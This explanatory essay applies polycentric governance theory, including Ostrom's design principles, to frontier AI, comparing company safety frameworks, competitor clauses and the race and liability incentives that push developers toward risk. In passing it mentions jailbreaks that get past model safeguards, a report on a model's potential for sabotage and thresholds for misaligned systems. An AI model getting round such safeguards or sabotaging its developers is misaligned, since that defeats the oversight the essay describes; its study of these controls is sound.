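# Polycentric governance of AI: how company rules, national law and international regimes interact

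## What polycentric governance is and who makes rules for frontier AI

Polycentric governance is an arrangement in which several partly independent decision centres make rules for the same activity and take account of one another. The idea grew out of studies of scientific research and city government, and political economists later applied it to fisheries, forests and the climate. It matters for artificial intelligence because no single authority governs the most capable AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train those models, publish their own safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then apply. US states, the US federal government, the European Union, other national governments and international bodies also make rules for these companies, or could. Some of the rules are binding and others are promises. The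 affected parties, meaning everyone who bears the consequences of a developer's decisions, include many people who are neither shareholders nor customers.

### From laboratories to city governments

The word "polycentric" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, who used it in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) to explain why science works without a manager. As Aligica and Tarko (2012) recount in *Polycentricity*, he argued that scientists pick their own problems and methods, and that their efforts add up because they all seek the truth. No authority could direct the search, since nobody knows in advance where it leads. Polanyi applied the same reasoning to markets to argue against central planning. He thought a planner could not gather all the facts about what people want and how to produce it, so an economy has to work these out by trial and error.

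Ten years later Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the term to American politics. They argued that the best scale differs from one public service to the next, so a region may do well with several governments of different sizes. They were answering reformers who thought the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of a typical metropolitan area were chaotic and wanted one government for the whole region.

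The three define "polycentric" as having many decision centres that are formally independent of each other, in a passage quoted at length in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016). Whether those centres form a system is, they write, "an empirical question in particular cases". The centres form one to the extent that they take each other into account when competing, make contracts and cooperate, or use a central mechanism to resolve conflicts.

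In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) describes the police studies that tested the reformers' case for centralisation in the 1970s. Across 80 metropolitan areas, she and her colleagues rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same citizens. The most efficient departments produced more output from the same inputs in areas with many departments than in areas with few. For support services such as radio communication and crime laboratories, however, areas with only a few producers did better.

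That finding applies only partly to AI. Ostrom draws on work on metropolitan areas to name three mechanisms behind the good results: small and medium-sized cities monitor performance and costs more closely, dissatisfied residents can move, and a small community can switch to another supplier. Someone worried about a frontier model trained in another country can't move out of its reach or hire a more careful developer instead.

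### The conditions

Polycentric governance has no single agreed definition. McGinnis, a political scientist at Indiana University, draws a six-part definition from the writings of the Ostroms and their colleagues. Two parts concern structure (several centres of authority, with overlapping jurisdictions), two concern process (the centres adjust to one another, and often set up new collaborations as they do so), and two concern outcomes (a regular social order, and tasks handled at an efficient scale, with room for self-government). Four conditions matter most when judging a real case.

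The first feature of polycentric governance is that it has several centres. For McGinnis, a centre is any place where someone in authority makes decisions for a definable group, so companies and voluntary associations qualify alongside governments. The decision-makers need not belong to the group they decide for. Two jurisdictions overlap if they share people, resources or institutions.

Each centre also needs real autonomy. Vincent Ostrom wrote in 1972 that in a polycentric political system many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships, while nobody has a final monopoly over legitimate force. Aligica and Tarko make this requirement more practical by requiring that at least one centre put differing views into practice, not just propose them. By that standard, an advisory panel is not a decision centre.

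Mutual adjustment comes next, meaning that the centres change what they do in response to one another. McGinnis takes the term from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who used it for the compromises that let rival factions live together. Adjustment rarely means that everyone adopts the same standard. It can also be harmful. The 1961 list includes competition, and two governments that loosen their rules in turn to attract the same company are taking account of each other.

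Shared overarching rules are the hardest condition to define. Vincent Ostrom admitted in 1972 that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected this part of Polanyi's idea, and McGinnis observes that Ostrom never specified the rules in any detail. Broadly, independent centres need a common framework of law and norms within which to compete, bargain and settle disputes. Aligica and Tarko add that participants must find the rules useful and have an orderly way of changing them. Otherwise, they expect a single centre to take over or disorder to set in. They regard a system as more fragile if outsiders design its rules or if the information that matters for decisions is private. The second weakness applies to frontier AI, because developers know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else does.

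Some scholars would include effective coordination in the definition of polycentric governance. McGinnis disagrees, and he seems right, because if governance had to work well to count as polycentric, nobody could ask whether polycentric governance works well. He uses "proto-polycentric" for a system whose centres overlap and adjust but may or may not deliver the hoped-for results. He also lists six traps that such systems tend to fall into, including unequal power, coordination failure and complexity, which can leave a citizen who faces a dozen authorities not knowing which to blame.

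### Fragmentation, federalism and multi-level governance

Fragmented governance, like polycentric governance, has many authorities with overlapping tasks, but they do not adjust to one another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example. By January 2025, about thirteen US states had executive orders on AI, mostly about its use in state government, but the orders did not define AI consistently. The mismatch suggests that few of the governors looked closely at what the others had written.

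Federalism divides power between a national government and its parts. In a strict federation, every unit sits inside exactly one larger unit, as when each town answers to one province and each province to the capital. McGinnis would call that country fragmented but still monocentric, because all authority comes from one source. Real federations are less strictly nested. Vincent Ostrom read the US constitution as an experiment in polycentricity and saw federalism as one way to put an aspect of it into practice. Whether state AI laws belong to a polycentric order therefore depends a good deal on how readily Congress uses its power to displace them, known as preemption.

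Finally, multi-level governance describes tasks spread over several levels, from local to supranational, without specifying how independent each level is. When the EU adopts a regulation and national agencies enforce it, governance has two levels, but the agencies cannot rewrite the regulation. Conversely, rival companies that keep revising their policies in response to each other's can show considerable mutual adjustment without any levels.

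### Ostrom's eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds, where it is hard to keep people out and where whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Comparing institutions that had lasted a long time with others that had failed, she looked for specific rules that explained success and found none that held everywhere. What the survivors had in common was more general. She published these regularities in 1990 as eight design principles. In plain words:

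1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people must contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
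6. Users have a quick, cheap and local way of settling disputes.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, its governance has several layers, the smaller inside the larger.

The principles came from communities that depended on the resource they were protecting, such as a fishing ground. AI safety differs from such a resource because using it does not deplete it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the principles more directly, to data, computing power and models that communities hold in common. For companies that own their models outright, the principles are more useful as questions to consider than as instructions to follow, and the third, seventh and eighth raise the most difficult questions.

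Garrido-Merchán regards the third principle, participation, as the sharpest line between a commons and the alternatives, because in a firm the owners set the rules and under a regulator the rules come from statute. A company safety framework falls on the firm's side of that line. Developers do help write the rules that restrict them, but their bad rules can harm strangers, unlike those of fishers, who lose their own catch. McGinnis's ideal also covers those strangers, since it holds that any group with a common problem should have several ways of dealing with it, and that any group the first one might harm should have the same right. On that reading, a framework that only the company can amend fails the third principle, even if its engineers wrote it with great care.

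Aligica and Tarko point out that people usually think it undesirable for firms to shape market regulation through lobbying, yet regard citizens' participation in lawmaking as the essence of democracy. Both views apply to frontier developers, which know the technology best and have the most money at stake. Much therefore depends on who else has a say when they help write the rules.

Ostrom's seventh principle, recognition of the right to organise, requires little of higher authorities. In her field cases, officials simply left the users' rules alone. A government that ignores a company's safety framework therefore satisfies the principle. It can do more by requiring the company to publish and follow the framework, which is known as enforced self-regulation. It can also refuse recognition. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI would deny recognition to the states, and competition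 authorities might deny it to rival developers who agreed to hold back a dangerous model. Companies may therefore need permission to take precautions together, although a company acting alone seldom does.

The eighth principle goes further and requires what Ostrom called nested enterprises, in which local institutions sit inside larger ones and each handles the problems of its own scale. Monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution then happen at several layers at once. A developer can halt a risky test the same afternoon, but only a government can fine a developer that fails to halt one, and holding rivals in two countries to the same rule requires some agreement between governments. McGinnis reports Ostrom's conclusion that self-government by a community was likely to last only within a broader polycentric system. If this is also true of AI companies, their rules probably need more than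 an authority's tolerance to last.

A polycentric system needs layers that can make their own decisions and that respond to each other. Nesting provides only the layers, so Garrido-Merchán goes too far in treating nesting and polycentricity as the same thing. An army, for example, is nested from platoon to general staff, but it is about as monocentric as an organisation can be.

### The rule-makers in late 2026

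A developer based in San Francisco that sells a model in Paris is subject to its own framework, California's rules and the European Union's rules for that model. The table shows who can ask what of such a company.

| Rule-maker | What it can require | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Tests and safeguards for its own models | Itself only, and it can amend them |
| Outside auditor | Access and answers that a contract or law grants | Only through that contract or law |
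| US state | Duties such as publishing a safety framework | Yes, unless federal law displaces them |
| US federal government | Conditions on exports and on its own purchases | Yes; its guidance and voluntary pledges do not |
| European Union | Documentation, testing and risk reduction | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Other national government | Whatever its own statutes allow | Differs by country |
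| International body | Principles, codes and reporting | Not on companies directly |

The entries are less stable than they look in a table. Faveri and colleagues recount that President Biden's executive order directed a federal standards agency to write guidelines for safe AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told departments to rescind what they had done under it. An authority can also hold the power to make rules for years without managing to use it. In Canada, a national AI bill got partway through Parliament but lapsed when the session ended.

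The bodies in the table only partly meet the four conditions. There are clearly several centres with overlapping jurisdictions, but there are fewer real decision centres than rows because some of the bodies have limited autonomy or influence. An auditor needs permission to work, Congress can take away a state's power, and an international body that can only recommend does not meet Aligica and Tarko's requirement that views be put into practice.

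The US constitution sets overarching rules for relations between Washington and the states, and the EU treaties do the same for Brussels and the member states. The United States, Europe and China share a much thinner framework, and the international institutions concerned with AI form what scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with no agreed hierarchy. Aligica and Tarko think that international law seems to fit the concept of polycentricity, though they do not work out the case. McGinnis (2016), in the companion paper *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, still treats it as an open question whether there are compelling reasons to adopt polycentric governance for the whole world.

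The remaining condition is mutual adjustment. Whether AI governance is polycentric in the strict sense or only crowded depends mostly on whether the bodies in the table change their rules in response to one another often enough. Faveri and colleagues describe an increasingly fragmented landscape in which firms cannot tell which principles and standards they should follow. That complaint may deserve slightly less weight because Google's philanthropic arm funded their report, and a company that sells in every market gains from simpler rules. They also describe rule-makers who hesitate between writing new rules and copying existing ones. A legislature that copies has at least looked at what others did. Stronger evidence of adjustment would be a company that tightens its framework because of a statute, a statute that adopts terms from company frameworks, or a regulator that accepts a report written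 for another regulator.

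## How companies write and apply their own safety frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. The basic rule in each framework ties safeguards to test results. Each company also assigns people to make decisions and people to carry out checks, and sets a procedure for changing the text.

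### One model from evaluation to release

Suppose a fictional developer has just trained a model called Heron and follows the rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Heron is much better at biology than its predecessor, so the safety team checks it against the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

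That definition doesn't include a test score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Heron's testers therefore choose their own, including question sets on laboratory work, long sessions with virologists, and perhaps a trial in which novices plan an experiment with and without the model. In these tests, Heron makes mistakes that an expert would catch, but nobody on the team is willing to say that it couldn't help a determined student.

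Real evaluations can also leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling out that a model had crossed it had become harder and more subjective than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra has critical cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale. Heron's developer takes the same cautious approach and treats the threshold as crossed.

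The developer must now have safeguards in place. Classifiers, smaller programs that run alongside the model, screen questions and answers for weapons content, with exemptions for vetted users. Outsiders earn bounties for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. The developer must also test whether these measures work. Anthropic has automated part of this testing. It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that in October 2026 it met a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined, by its own comparison.

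Heron's specialists write up the risks, and colleagues look for gaps in the argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, hear of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rival models already impose similar risks.

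Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover its models together every three to six months, rather than with each release. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors needs its own analysis when it goes on sale. If the company uses such a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

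The company doesn't have to get an outside review of its judgment on Heron unless the trust asks for one. Outside review is otherwise compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the separate threshold for automated AI research, and Heron has crossed only the weapons threshold. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

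A developer may later find one of its rules unworkable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

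### A threshold that is hard to define

Several of those changes concerned automated AI research. Anthropic worries about this capability because a company whose models speed up its own research could reach every other threshold quickly. In February it set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the output per researcher. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant twice the progress, and revised the definition again in July.

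Under the current text, there are two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The baseline is also demanding because it is the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

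METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the gap was narrow. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

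On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models", not on its current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they make it unclear how the rule on outside review applies, because the rule covers a model that has crossed the threshold and, read literally, no existing model has. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

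### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
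|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyber, manipulation and AI research, among others |
| Test | Evaluations chosen case by case, plus a written argument | Automated tests, with deeper expert study where needed | Early-warning tests that should flag a model before it reaches a level |
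| Safeguards | A fixed minimum for weapons; plans and reports for the rest | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Security and deployment measures that depend on the level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and scaling officer | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Outside check | Compulsory in narrow cases | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |
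| Who amends | The board, on the executives' proposal | The company | The company |

The choice of categories affects which dangers trigger safeguards. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber operations, and Williams and Freund note that it removed its earlier references to cyber operations without explanation. The finding that led OpenAI to issue a public warning about Astra would not have met any threshold in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI selects its categories by five criteria, which the news site The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Harms that fail the criteria or that OpenAI understands less well can go into a research category. A severe danger may therefore trigger no safeguards if nobody can yet measure it.

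The frameworks also differ in how much proof they require that safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the second version sets stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the passages on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because an outsider cannot show that OpenAI broke a standard without knowing how confident the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

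### Clauses about competitors

A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. All three developers have written competitor clauses to address this, which makes these clauses the clearest case of planned mutual adjustment in AI governance.

Anthropic's clause began as a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

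In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Before relaxing any safeguard, OpenAI commits to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to stay more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's version, which is broader and has fewer conditions, the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

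OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits how far standards can fall, but only relative to the least careful company. If two developers had this clause, they could not keep undercutting each other, because neither could drop below the other. But if a third developer with no framework released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, both could lower their own safeguards to slightly above that level, provided they judged that the extra risk was small.

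In the 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also replaced strict safeguards that it reserved the right to relax with a lower minimum that it will exceed in certain situations. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. If even one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay.

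These conditions are hard to meet. Developers do not see inside each other's laboratories, and one secretive competitor is enough to stop Anthropic from concluding that all of them are careful. Clear evidence of a safe lead will also be rare while several companies release models of similar strength within weeks of each other. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with its executives. The commitment to copy better safeguards is the most likely to matter, because it requires evidence about only one rival and can raise standards without anyone's permission.

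Williams and Freund take a fairly favourable view of the rewrite. They doubt that Anthropic would have paused, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments, without adding reports like its new ones. A further weakness of all the clauses is that the company that stands to gain from relaxing its rules also decides whether a rival's conduct justifies doing so.

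### How the frameworks fare on Ostrom's principles

The marks below rate company frameworks in general against Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles. They are based mostly on Anthropic's framework, which has the most detail on oversight, so they are probably too high for other companies' frameworks.

| Principle | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly | The company knows which models it covers, but the risks reach people far beyond its customers |
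| Fit and proportion | Partly | Safeguards grow with capability, but outsiders carry risk without sharing the revenue |
| Participation | No | Only executives and directors can change the rules |
| Monitoring | Partly | Staff and some outsiders see the evidence, but the company selects the outsiders |
| Graduated sanctions | No | There is no scale of penalties, and the company decides what follows a breach |
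| Dispute resolution | Partly | Employees have a channel for complaints; the public has none |
| Recognition | Yes | Governments leave companies free to write frameworks, and some now require them |
| Nesting | Partly | Some laws sit above the frameworks, but companies still judge for themselves which risks are acceptable |

The clearest failure is in public participation. The public has no formal chance to comment before a change takes effect. Outsiders can influence the wording, as they did in April when Anthropic clarified it after readers complained, but those readers had no right to an answer.

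Monitoring has improved the most. Anthropic may not choose reviewers with a financial interest in it, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice. The policy's minimum requirements did not cover this autumn's review, because Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold crossed, but the company opened its records to METR anyway. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage.

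The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may well be right. But the monitors Ostrom described used the resource themselves or answered to those who did, whereas METR could publish only what the company it was reviewing allowed.

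Company safety frameworks contain hardly any sanctions. If an employee reports a breach and an investigation confirms it, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It must tell the board if the breach poses a material safety risk, but need not tell the public. A small case from 2024 illustrates the usual remedy, which is to change the rule. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its framework extended the interval to six months. Its reason was sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but a fishery run on the principles Elinor Ostrom described would at least have warned the late party before changing the rule.

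### The case for letting companies write the rules

Companies answer such criticism by saying that they have the technical knowledge and that the rules must change as fast as the models. Anthropic writes that naming specific controls for future models proved "overly rigid". OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on evaluations from the previous few days and announced it the day after reaching it, which is faster than any legislature works.

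*On Private Governance*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a policy researcher outside the companies, argues that the first set of rules will probably be wrong because nobody yet knows how to measure the safety or reliability of AI systems. In the essay's view, governments change their rules slowly, with good reason, because they can imprison people who break them. Private bodies lack that power, so they can experiment more freely, and lawmakers can later adopt whatever works.

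The record supports part of this argument. Anthropic needed three attempts in under five months to define a single threshold, and a statute that adopted the February wording would have written its ambiguity into law. But knowing how to design a test for Heron does not qualify its developer to decide how much risk other people should accept from it. The essayist distinguishes private governance from governance by industry, and wants a range of groups in society to take part, with transparency rules and government oversight. A framework that one company writes, applies and amends is not private governance in that sense.

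Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund suggest steps the company could take before such third parties exist, including a minimum budget for its safety goals, board approval before it releases models above a set capability, and a commitment to work with new review organisations to give them a reason to form. They expect the cost to be fairly low, and none of these steps would slow the technical revisions that the companies say they need.

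## How companies' incentives differ from those of other affected people

A company that writes its own safety framework decides how much risk to accept. The fishers Elinor Ostrom studied also wrote their own rules, but they lived with the results, their competitors were neighbours under the same rules, and anyone on the shore could count the boats. A frontier developer differs from them in all three respects, and each difference gives it a reason to take more risk than other affected people would choose.

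### Four reasons for the gap

Most of the harm from a serious AI failure would fall on people outside the company that developed the system. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to someone other than the person making the decision. If Heron, the fictional model described earlier, helped a terrorist spread a disease, most of the victims would have no connection with its developer. The company's executives could fall ill too, but they are a handful of people among millions, so if they considered only themselves, they would take very little of the harm into account. Developers also create benefits that they can't charge for, such as faster vaccine research. Externalities can therefore make a company too slow to pursue some uses of AI, but they also lead it to spend too little on safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

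Courts can make a company pay its victims, but they can't collect more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger and spend too little on running it safely.

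In Shavell's model, care costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care increases. If an accident causes a loss L, the socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and below some level of wealth it takes none. This result holds under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any accident it causes. A negligence rule, under which it pays only if it was careless, gives a stronger incentive because taking proper care removes the liability.

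Rivalry can lower safety even among developers who expect a disaster to ruin them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

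In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows its own skill or anyone else's. If one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, so the cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1, a race between two bitter rivals (e = 1) ends in disaster half the time, and a race between five does so 80% of the time. Two rivals who mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5) take full precautions. These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and lose customers gradually.

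Developers also know more about the danger than anyone who might stop them. In *Nobody's Blueprint*, Kim (2026) notes that nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry. She argues that governments, which helped design the early internet, had no comparable part in building these models and so can't see where the technology is heading. A developer can keep a worrying result to itself or, as Anthropic did with METR, limit what a reviewer may publish. Kim adds that the companies don't fully understand their own models either, so disclosure can close only part of the gap.

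Openness may make a race worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the two bitter rivals learn each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader who sees that its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for federal law, takes nearly the opposite view, warning that a lack of shared measurements of AI-driven research could intensify competition. Both could be right, because the uninformed teams in the model don't tend to overestimate each other, whereas a real developer may think a secretive rival is closer than it is. In either case, the model gives no reason to withhold information about risks from a regulator that doesn't share it with competitors.

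### A worked example

An invented example shows how the four causes combine. A firm can spend nothing, $1 billion or $5 billion on safety before it releases a model. Spending more lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $2,000 billion, but the firm can lose at most $300 billion. All costs in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Society's total cost | Firm's cost | Firm's cost if delay helps rivals |
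|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1% | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Society's cost, in billions, is the safety spending plus the average loss. With no safety spending, that is 2% of 2,000, or 40. Spending 5 reduces the total to 9 (5 + 4), so society prefers to spend 5. The firm counts a loss of only 300 instead of 2,000. Its total is 4 if it spends 1 (1 + 3) and 5.6 if it spends 5 (5 + 0.6), so it prefers to spend 1, because the other 4 billion would mostly protect other people.

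If any safety work also delays the release and hands rivals business worth 3 billion, spending 1 billion on safety costs the firm 7 billion in total, spending 5 billion costs it 8.6 billion, and doing nothing still costs 6 billion. The firm therefore does nothing, although its managers would have spent 1 billion if they had no competitors. A rule that makes every rival accept the same delay removes the loss of business, so the firm spends 1 billion again. It still doesn't spend 5 billion, because the rule doesn't change the limit on what the firm can lose.

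A penalty can close the rest of the gap. If the state fines any firm that spends less than 5, and the rule binds all rivals, the firm will choose 5 once the expected fine exceeds 1.6, the difference between 5.6 and 4. If rivals abroad escape the rule and still gain 3 from the delay, the expected fine must exceed 2.6. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $16 billion even if the rule binds all rivals. That is far more than the fines in US state laws on frontier AI. The state must also collect the fine before a disaster, because afterwards the firm will have no money left to pay it.

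The firm's choice depends on its wealth, as Shavell describes. Without the race, and under strict liability, a firm that can lose less than $100 billion spends nothing, one that can lose between $100 billion and $500 billion spends 1, and a richer one spends 5. Under a negligence rule that treats 5 as proper care, the firm switches to 5 once it can lose $400 billion. A high market value is only partly reassuring, because a company's shares might be worth very little after it caused a catastrophe.

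The fourth cause, private knowledge, can mislead the people who set the rule. If the firm persuaded a regulator that the risks were a hundred times smaller than in the table, the regulator would calculate total costs of 0.4, 1.2 and 5.04 for the three options and conclude that no safety spending was needed. Kim's account of genetically modified crops in the 1990s suggests a remedy. Governments decided who had to demonstrate safety before a crop entered the food system. If the developer has to do so, not knowing the risks is a reason to delay a release rather than to allow it.

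Nobody knows the true probabilities in this example, and its single sum of money for a catastrophe hides hard choices about how to value lives. The example counts no benefits from the model, so it treats a delay as harmless to society, even though a delay could keep patients waiting for a new drug. It assumes that victims can prove who harmed them and that courts collect every dollar, which makes the firm look more careful than it might be. It also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk. Friehe (2007) shows in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* that some risk-averse injurers who could not pay for all the harm they might do spend more on care than some who could pay in full.

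### What makes developers more careful

Reputation is the most obvious restraint on companies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an exit poll from the November 2026 US election in which two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. A company that caused a visible accident could expect to lose customers and provoke new laws. But customers mostly pay for a model that works well and keeps their own data safe. A bank can switch developers after a leak, but it has little commercial reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Reputation is also a poor guide to dangers that haven't yet caused visible harm.

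Staff can have more influence because a developer can't easily replace its researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He paid half, then withdrew the rest after strong opposition from employees. Lovely (2026) published internal messages about the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Staff warned that the donations were hurting the company's reputation and could drive talent to Anthropic, according to a summary in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. Their warning worked because a rival with a more cautious image was hiring. However, the dispute was about a political gift. Protesting the release of a profitable model would cost employees more, since many own shares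 in the company.

Insurers could put a price on the danger. In the example, a fair premium for full cover at the middle level of spending would be $20 billion, but only $3 billion of that would cover losses the firm would otherwise bear, so the firm wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily. If the law required full cover, the firm would face society's costs of $40 billion, $21 billion and $9 billion and would choose to spend $5 billion, as long as the insurer could check its precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't check, Shavell finds that compulsory full cover backfires, because the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and so takes no care at all.

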